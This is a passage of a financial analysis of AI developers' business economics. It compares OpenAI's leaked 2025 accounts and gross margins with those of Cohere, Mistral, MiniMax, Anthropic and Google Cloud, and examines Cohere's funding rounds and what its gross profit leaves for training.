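| Gross profit | 1.05 | 5.57 | 5.3 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4 |

Dividing gross profit by revenue gives a margin of 28% for 2024 and 43% for 2025.

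The figures are very probably genuine. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that Zitron describes the documents as audited and gave the figures to the Financial Times, which confirmed them with people familiar with the matter. The line items add up, and the 2025 revenue matches the $13.1 billion that The Information had reported four months earlier. But the documents are not public, so outsiders can't read any notes on how OpenAI classifies its costs. The audit also doesn't cover the 33% and 70% margins, which OpenAI calculated for its own use or for investors.

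OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, but it included a $41.6 billion charge for the rising value of investors' convertible interests and warrants, partly offset by losses assigned to other owners. TechSpot puts the loss without the accounting adjustment at about $8 billion. That is close to the cash OpenAI used during the year, but its operating loss of $20.9 billion is the better measure of the business.

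### Why one margin fell while the other rose

OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025 to $8.4 billion, compared with its forecast of $6.6 billion, while its revenue grew 3.5 times. The extra $1.8 billion equals about 14% of revenue, enough to explain the whole gap between the 46% margin it expected and the 33% it got. Muppidi reports that OpenAI had to rent computing at short notice, at higher prices, because demand exceeded its plans. Anthropic gave much the same explanation for its third quarter of 2026. OpenAI also introduced products that need more computing per request, such as the video generator Sora and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

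OpenAI spent $4.5 billion of the $8.4 billion on paying users and $3.9 billion on free users. Readers can use this split to check what each margin includes.

| Costs subtracted from 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion | Cost, $ billion | Share left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inference for paying users | 4.5 | 66% |
| Cost of revenue in the leaked accounts | 7.5 | 43% |
| All inference | 8.4 | 36% |
| Costs implied by the adjusted gross margin | 8.8 | 33% |
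| Cost of revenue in the accounts plus all free inference | 11.4 | 13% |

The 66% is consistent with an average for the year, since it lies between the compute margins of 52% at the end of 2024 and 70% in October 2025. The 33% adjusted gross margin must include the cost of serving free users, because paid inference alone costs far less than $8.8 billion. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) also includes free use in the 33%, but estimates its cost at only $2.9 billion.

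OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, less than the $8.4 billion it reportedly spent on inference. If both figures are right, OpenAI recorded at least $0.9 billion of inference spending outside cost of revenue. The amount is probably larger, because cost of revenue should also include support staff and the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft.

Sales and marketing is the most likely category for the cost of computing for free users. Sevilla and colleagues suspected this before the accounts leaked, because press reports put OpenAI's marketing spending at $300 million for all of 2024 and $2 billion for the first half of 2025. Computing for free users would explain much of the increase.

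The figures are consistent with OpenAI having kept all free use out of cost of revenue. Paid inference cost $4.5 billion, Microsoft's reported 20% share would be $2.6 billion, and the other costs implied by the 33% margin come to about $0.4 billion. The total is $7.5 billion, which matches the figure in the accounts.

Two other leaked figures make that match less convincing. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* reports that Microsoft received only $866 million under the revenue share in the first three quarters of 2025. If the full-year payment was about $1.3 billion, cost of revenue excluded roughly $2.6 billion of free use and included the other $1.3 billion. Of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, it booked only $527 million as sales and marketing. So if OpenAI booked all $3.9 billion of free use as marketing, other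 suppliers must have provided at least $3.4 billion of the computing. OpenAI may instead have booked some of the free use as research. It seems safe to conclude that the 43% leaves out a large part of the cost of free users, but not that it leaves out all of it or that OpenAI booked all of it as marketing.

This could explain the entire rise from 28%. If sales and marketing spending had grown only as fast as revenue, it would have reached $3.9 billion in 2025, $1.8 billion less than the actual figure. Moving that $1.8 billion into cost of revenue would lower the 2025 margin to 29%, almost the same as in 2024. But some of the $1.8 billion must have paid for salespeople and advertising, and the compute margin rose strongly, so part of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI spent less on computing per dollar of revenue from paying users, while the cost of free users grew fast enough to pull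 the adjusted margin down.

The 40% adjusted margin for 2024 is harder to explain. OpenAI's compute margin rose from 35% to 52% during the year, which implies that inference for paying users cost about $2 billion. If total inference costs quadrupled after 2024, they were about $2.1 billion that year. That leaves almost nothing for free users, although ChatGPT already had a great many. The 40% figure may therefore exclude some of the cost of serving free users, in which case part of the fall to 33% came from counting more of that cost.

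### Whether OpenAI loses money on its customers

Zitron had long argued that OpenAI spends more on serving customers than those customers pay. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* calculates the 28% and 43% margins from his figures and argues that they refute this claim. On that reading, OpenAI resembles early Amazon rather than MoviePass, and enough growth could eventually pay for training.

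Obsolete goes too far in treating the 43% margin as already covering the cost of serving hundreds of millions of free users. Its main conclusion still holds, because adding all $3.9 billion of free inference to the cost of revenue leaves a gross margin of 13%, and that calculation probably counts some of the free use twice. The accounts are much better evidence for Zitron's broader worry about OpenAI's losses, since research alone cost more than three times the gross profit.

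### OpenAI's 70% and Cohere's 70%

OpenAI's figure is a compute margin for October 2025, after a year of improvement. Cohere's is a gross margin averaged over the whole year, which should also subtract the costs of support and installation. Both differences should raise OpenAI's figure relative to Cohere's, but OpenAI pays for nearly all the computing its customers use, while most of Cohere's customers buy their own.

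A comparison of the cost of serving paying customers should use OpenAI's full-year margin of 66% and a Cohere margin that includes the computing its customers pay for. If private customers spend as much on computing as they pay Cohere, its margin falls to 38%, as calculated earlier. That margin still includes the cost of support staff, which OpenAI's compute margin leaves out. If Cohere's own delivery costs were entirely for support, excluding them would raise its margin to 54%. If customers spend only half as much on computing, the range becomes 49 to 70%. On this basis, OpenAI's margin was probably at least level with Cohere's and may have been well above it.

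The result reverses if the margin is meant to show how much of each dollar of revenue a company keeps for research and other spending. Cohere doesn't pay for its customers' chips, so its 70% needs no adjustment for them. OpenAI pays to serve free users, which lowers its margin to 33%. If that figure also leaves Microsoft's share of revenue out of costs, as the calculation above suggests, subtracting a full 20% of revenue would leave 13%.

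| Basis, for 2025 | OpenAI | Cohere |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue left after computing for paying customers, whoever buys the chips | 66% | 38 to 70% |
| Gross margin from each company's own accounts or memo | 43% | about 70% |
| Revenue left after the company's own delivery costs, free users included | 13 to 33% | about 70% |

The Cohere column assumes that it has few free users and that its gross margin really does include support.

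Anthropic's margins show how much difference free users make. The company expected a compute margin of 53% by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder, compared with a gross margin of about 40% for the year. OpenAI had a higher compute margin than Anthropic but a lower adjusted gross margin.

### Free users, subscribers and businesses

Each free user cost OpenAI little, but together they lowered its margin by 30 percentage points. The $3.9 billion cost of serving them in 2025 works out to roughly $4.50 per person, based on the more than 860 million people who used ChatGPT each week without paying in early 2026. The average number of free users in 2025 was lower, so the actual cost per person was somewhat higher.

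OpenAI intends to recover some of this through advertising. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026 and that by August they were bringing in about $1 billion a year. OpenAI had forecast spending $4.8 billion on inference for free users in 2026, so advertising at that rate would cover about a fifth of it.

Subscriptions bring in a fixed amount however much the subscriber uses them. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) reports that the most popular plan has cost $20 a month since February 2023. At that price, a subscriber who asks a few questions a week is very profitable, but one who generates images all day may not be, so OpenAI limited its most demanding features after first letting people experiment with them. As models do more work per request, the margin on a subscription shrinks unless computing gets cheaper at the same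 pace or subscribers move to the $100 and $200 plans.

Businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software mostly pay for what they use, so revenue and computing use rise together. This makes the margin steadier, though price cuts reduce it directly. Large companies also need more sales and support staff than consumers do. OpenAI has not published a separate margin for business use, but growth in that business helps the overall margin by adding revenue without adding free users.

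OpenAI's own forecasts from February 2026 depend heavily on that effect. The margins below follow from its forecasts of revenue and inference.

| | 2025, actual | 2026, forecast | 2030, forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue, $ billion | 13.1 | 30 | about 280 |
| Inference, $ billion | 8.4 | 14.1 | about 85 |
| Share of inference used by free users | 46% | 34% | 6% |
| Revenue left after inference for paying users | 66% | 69% | 72% |
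| Revenue left after all inference | 36% | 53% | 70% |

OpenAI expects its margin on paying users to improve only slightly. Almost all of the forecast rise in its overall margin comes from free use becoming a minor cost, partly because OpenAI hopes to sell subscriptions to more free users and earn advertising revenue from others. The forecast therefore depends more on consumer behaviour than on computing costs, and OpenAI missed its last margin forecast by 13 percentage points within a year.

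### Revenue and losses in 2026

The only gross margin available for 2026 is 39%, for the first quarter. 龙, in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, gives revenue of $5.7 billion and a cost of revenue of $3.5 billion, and describes the margin as an improvement on 33% a year earlier. 张 describes it as a fall from 42% for all of 2025.

Both can be right. Revenue had roughly tripled in a year, so it was about $1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025. If the margin was 33% then and 43% for the full year, it averaged about 44% over the last three quarters of 2025, before falling to 39%. (The 33% for that quarter would have nothing to do with the adjusted 33% for the year, though the two are easy to confuse.)

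Like the 43% margin, the 39% margin seems to leave out much of the cost of free users. Research cost $8.6 billion in the quarter and the operating loss was $9.3 billion, which implies about $2.9 billion for marketing and administration. That is 51% of revenue, compared with 56% in 2025. The share should have fallen much further if OpenAI had moved the cost of free users into cost of revenue.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Operating loss, $ billion | Operating margin | Adjusted loss, $ billion | Adjusted operating margin |
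|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 5.7 | 9.3 | −163% | about 7.0 | about −123% |
| Second | 6.7 | 12.3 | −184% | 10.1 | −150% |
| Third | 10.0 | about 13.5 | about −135% | 10.9 | −109% |

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the third-quarter revenue and the adjusted results for the second and third quarters. The adjusted loss excludes stock-based pay, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts at $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Adding it back gives the $13.5 billion loss. The adjusted loss for the first quarter is also approximate because it was calculated by subtracting $2.3 billion of stock-based pay.

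OpenAI's losses are still growing in dollars, but more slowly than its revenue. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and the adjusted loss by $0.8 billion, so its spending rose by about $4.1 billion. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, on revenue of $17 billion. The revenue figures somewhat overstate the difference in size between the two companies, because OpenAI counts only its share of some sales through partners.

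Businesses brought in most of the new revenue. Consumer subscriptions supplied about 60% of the total in early 2026, but in November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that business revenue had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half. If that revenue doubled from the previous quarter to at least $5 billion, it accounted for at least $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase.

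OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. Landymore reports that this was $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. The earlier figure of $70 billion can hardly have been the actual rate and was more likely a forecast. At that rate, OpenAI would have earned $5.8 billion in one month, leaving only $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for the other two months. That is less than it earned in an average two months of the spring. The $50 billion figure is consistent with the quarter's total if revenue grew by about 25 percent each month.

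At that rate, OpenAI was about 125 times Cohere's size, but the two were growing at similar speeds. OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled in the year to September, while Cohere's ARR increased by a factor of about 2.65.

OpenAI's gross margin may well have improved in the third quarter. If free users cost about $1.2 billion a quarter, as OpenAI had forecast, they took up 12% of revenue, down from 30% in 2025. Lower prices and any computing rented at short notice would have lowered the margin.

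## Other suppliers and the contest for business customers

Mistral, a Paris company launched in 2023, is the closest match to Cohere among Western developers. It sells models that customers can download, adapt and run on their own servers, and it promises them the same control over their data as Cohere does. Mistral wrote in August 2026 that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. Its margin would therefore be the best check on Cohere's 70%, but Mistral hasn't published it. The Chinese developer MiniMax and Google's cloud business do publish margins, but they resemble Cohere much less.

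| Supplier | Latest size | Growth over a year | Margin | Comparable with Cohere's figures? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Cohere | ARR of about $400 million, September 2026 | 165% | About 70% gross, 2025 | |
| Mistral | ARR of $1 billion, forecast for the end of 2026 | Not given | Not published | ARR roughly, if little of it is rented computing |
| MiniMax | Revenue of $117 million, first half of 2026 | 283% | 17.9% gross | Margin only after allowing for who buys the chips |
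| Google Cloud | Revenue of $30.7 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 103% | 36.2% operating | No |

### Mistral's move into data centres

Mistral's finance chief forecast ARR of $1 billion in a September interview with Reuters (Howcroft and Landauro). If Cohere keeps growing by about 20% a quarter, its ARR will be around $480 million at the end of the year, about half of Mistral's forecast.

Investors nevertheless value Cohere and Mistral about equally. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced €3 billion in new funding at a valuation above €21 billion, or about US$24 billion. Cohere's valuation of C$35.7 billion is about US$25 billion. Cohere's investors are paying roughly twice as much per dollar of expected ARR as Mistral's.

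Part of the reason may be what each company sells. Mistral also rents out computing capacity, which normally earns a lower margin than software. Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European infrastructure, but it isn't clear how much of the $1 billion comes from such deals.

Mistral is also taking on the expense that Cohere told its investors it had avoided. Laurent (2026) reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* that it borrowed $830 million in March to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips, which works out at about $60,000 each. Spread over an assumed five years, that is $166 million a year before electricity and interest. At $1 billion of revenue, this would take about 17 percentage points off Mistral's gross margin if all the chips were used to serve customers, but wouldn't affect the margin if they were used for training.

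Mistral shares the risk of building computing capacity by selling it in advance. In August, ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, CMA CGM and the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts bought several years' worth of capacity that Mistral had not yet built, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral plans to build up to one gigawatt by 2030. Customers who commit in advance pay for idle hours, much as a bank does when it owns its machines, but the chips, debt and depreciation stay in Mistral's accounts. Cohere may face something similar once it starts spending the C$1.7 billion it has promised for computing in Canada.

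### MiniMax's falling margin

MiniMax runs its models for its customers and charges business users mainly by the number of tokens. Its revenue nearly quadrupled in a year, and its gross margin rose from 12.1% to 17.9%. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* credits more efficient infrastructure.

A comparison with the previous six months looks much worse. KrASIA reports a gross profit of $20.1 million and a margin of 25.4% for all of 2025. Subtracting the first half leaves $16.4 million of gross profit on $48.6 million of revenue for the second half, a 34% margin.

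| Half-year | Revenue, $ million | Gross profit, $ million | Gross margin | Share of revenue from business services |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First half of 2025 | 30.4 | 3.7 | 12.1% | 30% |
| Second half of 2025 | 48.6 | 16.4 | 34% | 35% |
| First half of 2026 | 116.6 | 20.8 | 17.9% | 63% |

MiniMax's margin nearly halved within six months. Revenue rose by $68 million but gross profit by only $4.4 million, or about six cents of each extra dollar. The margin fell as developers and companies overtook consumers as MiniMax's main source of revenue, which looks similar to Z.ai's experience with cloud services. However, the half-year margin covers consumers and businesses together, so lower prices or more expensive video generation could also have caused the fall.

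Demand for these services was growing very fast. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) puts MiniMax's ARR at $800 million in August, more than three times the annual rate of its first-half revenue and about twice Cohere's ARR a month later. But MiniMax's margin was much lower. Even if Cohere's margin is cut to 38% to account for customers using their own chips, it is still twice MiniMax's.

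### Google Cloud

Google Cloud's operating margin was 36.2%, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). This margin is calculated after subtracting salaries, sales and administration costs. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives operating income of $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, when the margin was about 24%.

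The 36.2% margin is a poor measure of the profitability of Google's models because Google Cloud also sells storage, databases, office software and computing capacity for other developers' models. Its parent, Alphabet, books much of the cost of developing general AI models outside the cloud segment, so the margin excludes a large part of the cost of producing Gemini. It also reflects only part of the recent spending on chips and buildings, because Alphabet spreads those costs over several years. Alphabet invested $51.4 billion in the quarter, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion.

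Google Cloud's size matters more for Cohere. At its third-quarter rate, Google Cloud takes in revenue equal to Cohere's ARR in about 29 hours. Customers had signed contracts for another $514 billion by the middle of the year, according to Alphabet (2026), though AI developers renting computing capacity probably account for much of that.

### Surveys and card payments

Two regular measurements show how businesses divide their spending on AI, and Cohere barely figures in either.

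Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Cohere shared the remaining 12% with Meta, Mistral and many smaller suppliers.

Menlo gains if Anthropic looks like the market leader, but payment records from Ramp support its ranking. Ramp provides company cards and pays bills for tens of thousands of American businesses. In April 2026 about 34% of those businesses were paying Anthropic and 32% were paying OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led. Ramp counts paying companies instead of dollars. Menlo's estimate and Ramp's figures both predate the summer of 2026, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue reached 3.6 times its first-quarter level.

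Neither measurement is well suited to detecting Cohere's sales. Menlo's main category covers access bought through an interface, so it leaves out a bank that pays a yearly licence for software on its own servers. Large banks and ministries generally don't run their purchasing through a service like Ramp. Both samples are American, but about 45% of Cohere's revenue came from outside the United States in 2025. When Fujitsu or LG resells a Cohere product, the customer's payment records list the reseller rather than Cohere.

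Cohere's absence from these data is therefore weak evidence about its sales to banks and governments, but better evidence that it has few customers among the ordinary American companies that choose a model and pay by card, where much of the recent growth has been.

### Who the customers are

Anthropic's prospectus lists 11,900 customers that each spend more than $100,000 a year. Even at $100,000 each, they would bring in $1.2 billion a year, three times Cohere's ARR. They must spend much more on average, since Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter.

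| Supplier | Customers counted | Average yearly spending per customer |
|---|---|---:|
| Mistral | More than 125 | Up to $8 million |
| Anthropic | 11,900 above $100,000 a year | Up to $4.8 million |
| Cohere | 300 | About $1.3 million |
| OpenAI | More than 1 million businesses | About $20,000 |

These averages are rough. Mistral's is its year-end forecast divided by its September customer count. Anthropic's is based on the assumption that its large customers supply all its business revenue, which is 85% of its total revenue. OpenAI's is based on business revenue of about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and a customer count from before the February memo. Cohere's count of 300 customers probably includes only organisations that use North.

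Still, the table shows that frontier labs serve big institutions too. Anthropic has about 40 times as many six-figure customers as the total number of customers Cohere reports. OpenAI's low average comes from its huge number of small accounts. That average doesn't show how many large accounts OpenAI has.

Averages can also hide a lot of risk, because a company with 300 customers could easily depend on a few of them. Anthropic gets much more revenue from its five largest customers than an average of a few million dollars each would suggest. Cohere has not published its largest customers' share of revenue or its revenue retention, which is how much last year's customers spend this year.

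### A price cut reaches Cohere indirectly

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in 2026. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million, or 3.4%. Anthropic was short of computing capacity at the time and would normally have had little reason to charge less, so it probably either feared losing customers or gave discounts in return for larger commitments.

A bank that runs Cohere's software on its own machines doesn't pay those prices, but it can compare them with its own costs. The bank in the earlier example spends $500,000 on computing and $500,000 on Cohere's licence. Suppose a rival offers a hosted model of the same quality for $1 million, then cuts the price by 20%.

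| | Before the cut | After the cut, if Cohere matches it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rival's hosted price | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Bank's own computing | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cohere's licence | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Cohere's support costs | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cohere's gross profit | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Cohere's gross margin | 80% | 67% |

The bank's chips cost the same, so the whole reduction has to come out of Cohere's licence fee. If the rival cuts its price by 20%, Cohere has to cut its fee by 40%, which halves its gross profit. Its gross margin falls by much less, which is another reason not to judge Cohere's position by gross margin alone.

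The rival may not suffer as much. If it lowered its price because its chips now process more tokens per hour, its profit from serving the bank could stay the same. The bank can also use a more efficient model from Cohere to make its own chips more productive, but this saves little money unless it has other work for the chips or can delay buying more.

Cohere doesn't have to match the price cut if the bank will pay extra to keep its data on its own premises. In this example, the bank would have to value that control at $200,000 a year, or 25% of the hosted service's price, and each further cut to that price would increase the premium.

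Prices can also rise. Z.ai doubled its average price in 2026 because demand was strong. A chip shortage could push hosted prices up again, which would make a bank's earlier decision to buy its own machines look sensible.

### Free models on the bank's own hardware

Free models can undercut Cohere on price while letting customers keep their data in-house. Cohere's own Command A+ is free for commercial use, and there are many free alternatives. OpenAI released a model in August 2025 that runs on a single 80 GB chip, half the hardware that Command A needs. Z.ai and other Chinese developers publish most of their best models.

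Mistral has already responded to this. TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) reports that Mistral's customers will be able to use its own models for general tasks and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for complex coding or agents. A developer doesn't normally send customers to a competitor's model for the most demanding work unless it thinks they would go there anyway. Cohere similarly hosts DeepSeek and Qwen on Model Vault. Both companies can earn money this way, but any company with chips can offer the same service, so the margins are likely to be thin.

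Only the model's licence is free. The bank still needs people to install the model, connect it to its documents, restrict what each employee can see, and fix it when it breaks. Assuming an engineer costs $250,000 a year, two engineers would use up the $500,000 the bank saved by not paying Cohere, so Cohere's licence is a fair deal for a single installation.

A large bank with 20 such installations, however, would pay Cohere $10 million at the same price. A team of ten engineers would cost $2.5 million and could probably look after all 20, since most of the work is the same each time. Free models therefore threaten Cohere's largest contracts most, and Cohere would have to offer big discounts to keep them.

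American companies showed little sign of rushing to free models in late 2025. Menlo found that free models' share of business use had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year. But the survey again misses companies, such as banks, that download a model and run it on their own chips, because they pay no developer.

### Will customers pay for control?

Cohere and Mistral both argue that regulated companies and governments need to control where their data goes and which supplier they depend on. On dependence, Mistral's finance chief told Howcroft and Landauro that "there is politics involved in the access of these solutions". A foreign government can order a supplier to stop serving certain customers. Those customers would immediately lose access to models the supplier hosts, but could keep using models installed on their own machines, although the updates may end.

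Named contracts support the argument to varying degrees.

- HSBC and Airbus are customers of Mistral and don't appear in its list of investors, so they presumably chose it for the product. The Royal Bank of Canada plays a similar role for Cohere as an early user of North.
- ASML is a customer too, but it also led Mistral's previous funding round. Its purchases help the value of its own shares in Mistral, so they are weaker evidence of what an ordinary company would pay.
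- Mistral has an agreement with Humain, a Saudi AI company, worth hundreds of millions of euros and aimed at regulated industries. That would be a very large sale by Cohere's standards. But Mistral may also use Humain's data centres, so some of the money could flow the other way.
- Canada's investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere shows that a government will pay to have a domestic supplier. It is a purchase of shares, and so doesn't show that Canadian departments want to use the software.

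Demand for control is real but still small. If Mistral reaches $1 billion and Cohere about $480 million, their combined total at the end of 2026 will be less than 2% of Anthropic's run rate in October.

The argument also doesn't explain why a bank would pay Cohere for a model, which matters for Cohere's margin. Its points about data and dependence are reasons for a bank to run a model on its own servers, but they apply equally to a free one. The best candidate reasons to pay are North, which would take a bank years to build, and having a supplier who is answerable when something goes wrong. Having a supplier from a friendly country may also matter to governments that won't install Chinese software.

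### Stronger models through a familiar supplier

The frontier labs no longer have to win over each bank's security department on their own. A bank that already keeps records with Amazon, Google or Microsoft can add Claude or another leading model to its existing contract, in a region it has approved and with access rules it has already tested. These cloud partners brought Anthropic an estimated $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, about 20 times Cohere's annual recurring revenue.

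Alphabet says nearly 90% of the hundred largest American companies use Gemini Enterprise, Google's agent platform for businesses and a direct competitor of Cohere's North. "Use" could mean a trial by one department, so the figure is better evidence of access than of spending. Still, Google already has the access that Cohere's sales staff have to work for. Google also supplies Gemini on machines inside the customer's own building, including ones with no internet connection. That weakens Cohere's claim to offer something the frontier labs don't, although the customer still depends on Google and can't adapt the model as freely as a downloaded one.

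The frontier labs also have the advantage in model quality. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* describes Mistral as clearly outdistanced, especially since Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but suggests that it may find a market elsewhere. Cohere's position is harder to judge because it introduced Command A+ by stressing the improvement over its own earlier models, which companies tend to do when a comparison with the leaders would be unflattering.

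How much a stronger model matters depends on the job. Finding the right clause in a bank's loan agreements and drafting a summary of it takes good search and a competent model, and a stronger model would add little that the bank would notice. A stronger model helps more when an agent works for hours on the bank's software, because a mistake in an early step can ruin all the later ones. Businesses spent heavily on that kind of work in 2026, and most of the money went to companies with stronger models than Cohere's.

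A bank can also buy both, using Cohere for records that must stay on its own premises and Claude for programming. The growth figures are consistent with this. Cohere is still adding about as much ARR each quarter as it did in 2025, so the frontier labs don't seem to be taking its customers. But nearly all the new spending has gone to other suppliers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by almost $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

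Renewals will be a harder test for Cohere than new sales. Many of the contracts behind its 2025 growth run for several years, and customers signed them before Command A+ was free, before the 2026 price cuts and before Mistral offered GLM. When those contracts expire, customers can ask for a lower price and name several alternatives.

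## What gross profit leaves for training and research

At a 70% margin, the $240 million of ARR in the February memo would produce at most about $168 million a year in gross profit. Cohere's actual gross profit for 2025 was probably around $86 million. ARR had reached roughly $400 million in September 2026, which would raise annual gross profit to about $280 million if the margin is still 70%, though Cohere has not confirmed that it is. Gross profit has to pay for training, research, sales and administration, and investors have to cover any shortfall.

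Anthropic and OpenAI had lower margins in 2025 but far more gross profit.

| 2025 | Cohere | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | about $123 million | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Gross margin | about 70% | about 40% | 43% |
| Gross profit | about $86 million | about $1.8 billion | $5.57 billion |
| Training or research | Not published | $4.1 billion | $19.18 billion |

Anthropic's $4.1 billion comes from press reports and covers only training. It fits the prospectus fairly well, since roughly $4.6 billion of Anthropic's computing expense that year probably went on something other than delivering its services. OpenAI's $19.18 billion comes from the leaked accounts and includes researchers' pay and data as well as computing, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Gross profit covered less than half of Anthropic's training costs and less than a third of OpenAI's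 research costs.

### Why revenue matters more than margin

Suppose two developers each want to train a $1 billion model. The first has $400 million of revenue and a 70% gross margin, so its gross profit is $280 million. The second has $4 billion of revenue and a 40% margin, so its gross profit is $1.6 billion, enough to pay for the model and have $600 million left. Even with a 100% margin, the first developer would have only $400 million of gross profit, too little to pay for the model.

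At a 70% gross margin, Cohere would need about $5.9 billion of revenue to cover Anthropic's 2025 training bill. That is nearly 15 times Cohere's ARR in September 2026. If ARR kept growing by 20% a quarter, it would reach that level in a little under four years, but the leading developers would presumably be spending much more by then.

Cohere doesn't have to match that bill to make useful models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Command A+ uses 25 billion parameters for each token. Assuming Cohere trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run would need about 2.1 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $6 million.

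Cohere's gross profit could easily pay for a run like that. The full cost of a model is much higher, because researchers run many experiments before the final run, some runs fail, and salaries and data cost money. But the calculation suggests that Cohere can keep making models for two-chip machines without huge outside funding. A run with 30 times as much computation would cost about $190 million before salaries, more than twice Cohere's estimated gross profit for 2025.

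Cohere wants to make larger models. It plans to train a new generation of frontier models and launch a cybersecurity product called Cohere Cyber, according to an article on the October funding round by the Chinese technology site 智东西, *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026).

### Cohere's own spending

Cohere has not published its payroll, training costs, operating loss or annual cash use. Public information about the money it has raised is much better.

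| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---:|---:|
| September 2021 | $40 million | |
| February 2022 | $125 million | |
| 2023 | about $270 million | |
| Summer 2024 | $500 million | $5.5 billion |
| August 2025 | $500 million | $6.8 billion |
| September 2025 | $100 million | about $7 billion |
| October 2026 | up to about $5 billion | $20.5 billion before the new money |

Sacra gives the first two amounts, and the third is converted from 智东西's figure of about C$380 million. BetaKit reports the 2024 and August 2025 rounds and describes the second as entirely equity. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reports that the Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus Capital Management invested the next $100 million. Because the Canadian government owns the bank, it had an indirect stake in Cohere a year before announcing a direct one.

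Before October 2026, Cohere had raised about $1.5 billion in seven years. OpenAI spent that much on research roughly every month in 2025.

The dates of Cohere's funding rounds also give a rough idea of how fast it might have been spending. If it used up the whole $500 million it raised in 2024 in the roughly 13 months before the next round, it was spending about $38 million a month more than it took in. By comparison, its gross profit in 2025 was about $7 million a month. The actual monthly shortfall could be far lower, since companies try to raise money well before they run out, or somewhat higher if Cohere was also spending money it raised in 2023. The $38 million figure is a guess about scale, not an estimate of Cohere's losses.

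Cohere's staff costs will rise because it has promised the Canadian government at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030. Assuming each employee costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, 1,000 of them would cost $200 million a year. That is more than Cohere's estimated revenue for 2025 and about 70% of its current annualized gross profit.

### The October 2026 funding round

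Cohere is trying to raise up to C$7 billion, or about $5 billion. The two valuations in press coverage, $20.5 billion and C$35.7 billion, describe the same deal. *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, cites Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, as saying that the $20.5 billion excludes the new money. Adding $5 billion gives $25.5 billion, or roughly C$35.7 billion, though this figure will be lower if Cohere raises less.

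Dina reports that Cohere completed only the first part of the round in October and declined to give its size, although Chadwick told Bloomberg that it included "most of" the round. Some of that money may be promised rather than already paid, because the Canadian government will pay its share in stages.

The Canadian government will own about 4.5% of Cohere if it invests its full C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion) at the same price as other investors and the round reaches its target. The government has not published the terms, so the stake could differ.

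Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, leads the round with $600 million. It committed the money in April 2026, when the Aleph Alpha merger was announced, through what Sacra calls structured financing. The term usually means that the investor gets protections ordinary shareholders lack, such as a right to be repaid first, but these terms aren't public either. Schwarz also owns a cloud business, STACKIT, on which Cohere will offer a service for European customers, so some of Schwarz's investment may come back to it as cloud fees. Nvidia is in a similar position because it invests in Cohere and sells the chips Cohere needs.

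Canada and Schwarz together account for about $1.7 billion, a third of the target. The sources do not break down the rest, which would come from Nvidia, Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital, Inovia Capital, Prosperity7 Ventures and any later investors.

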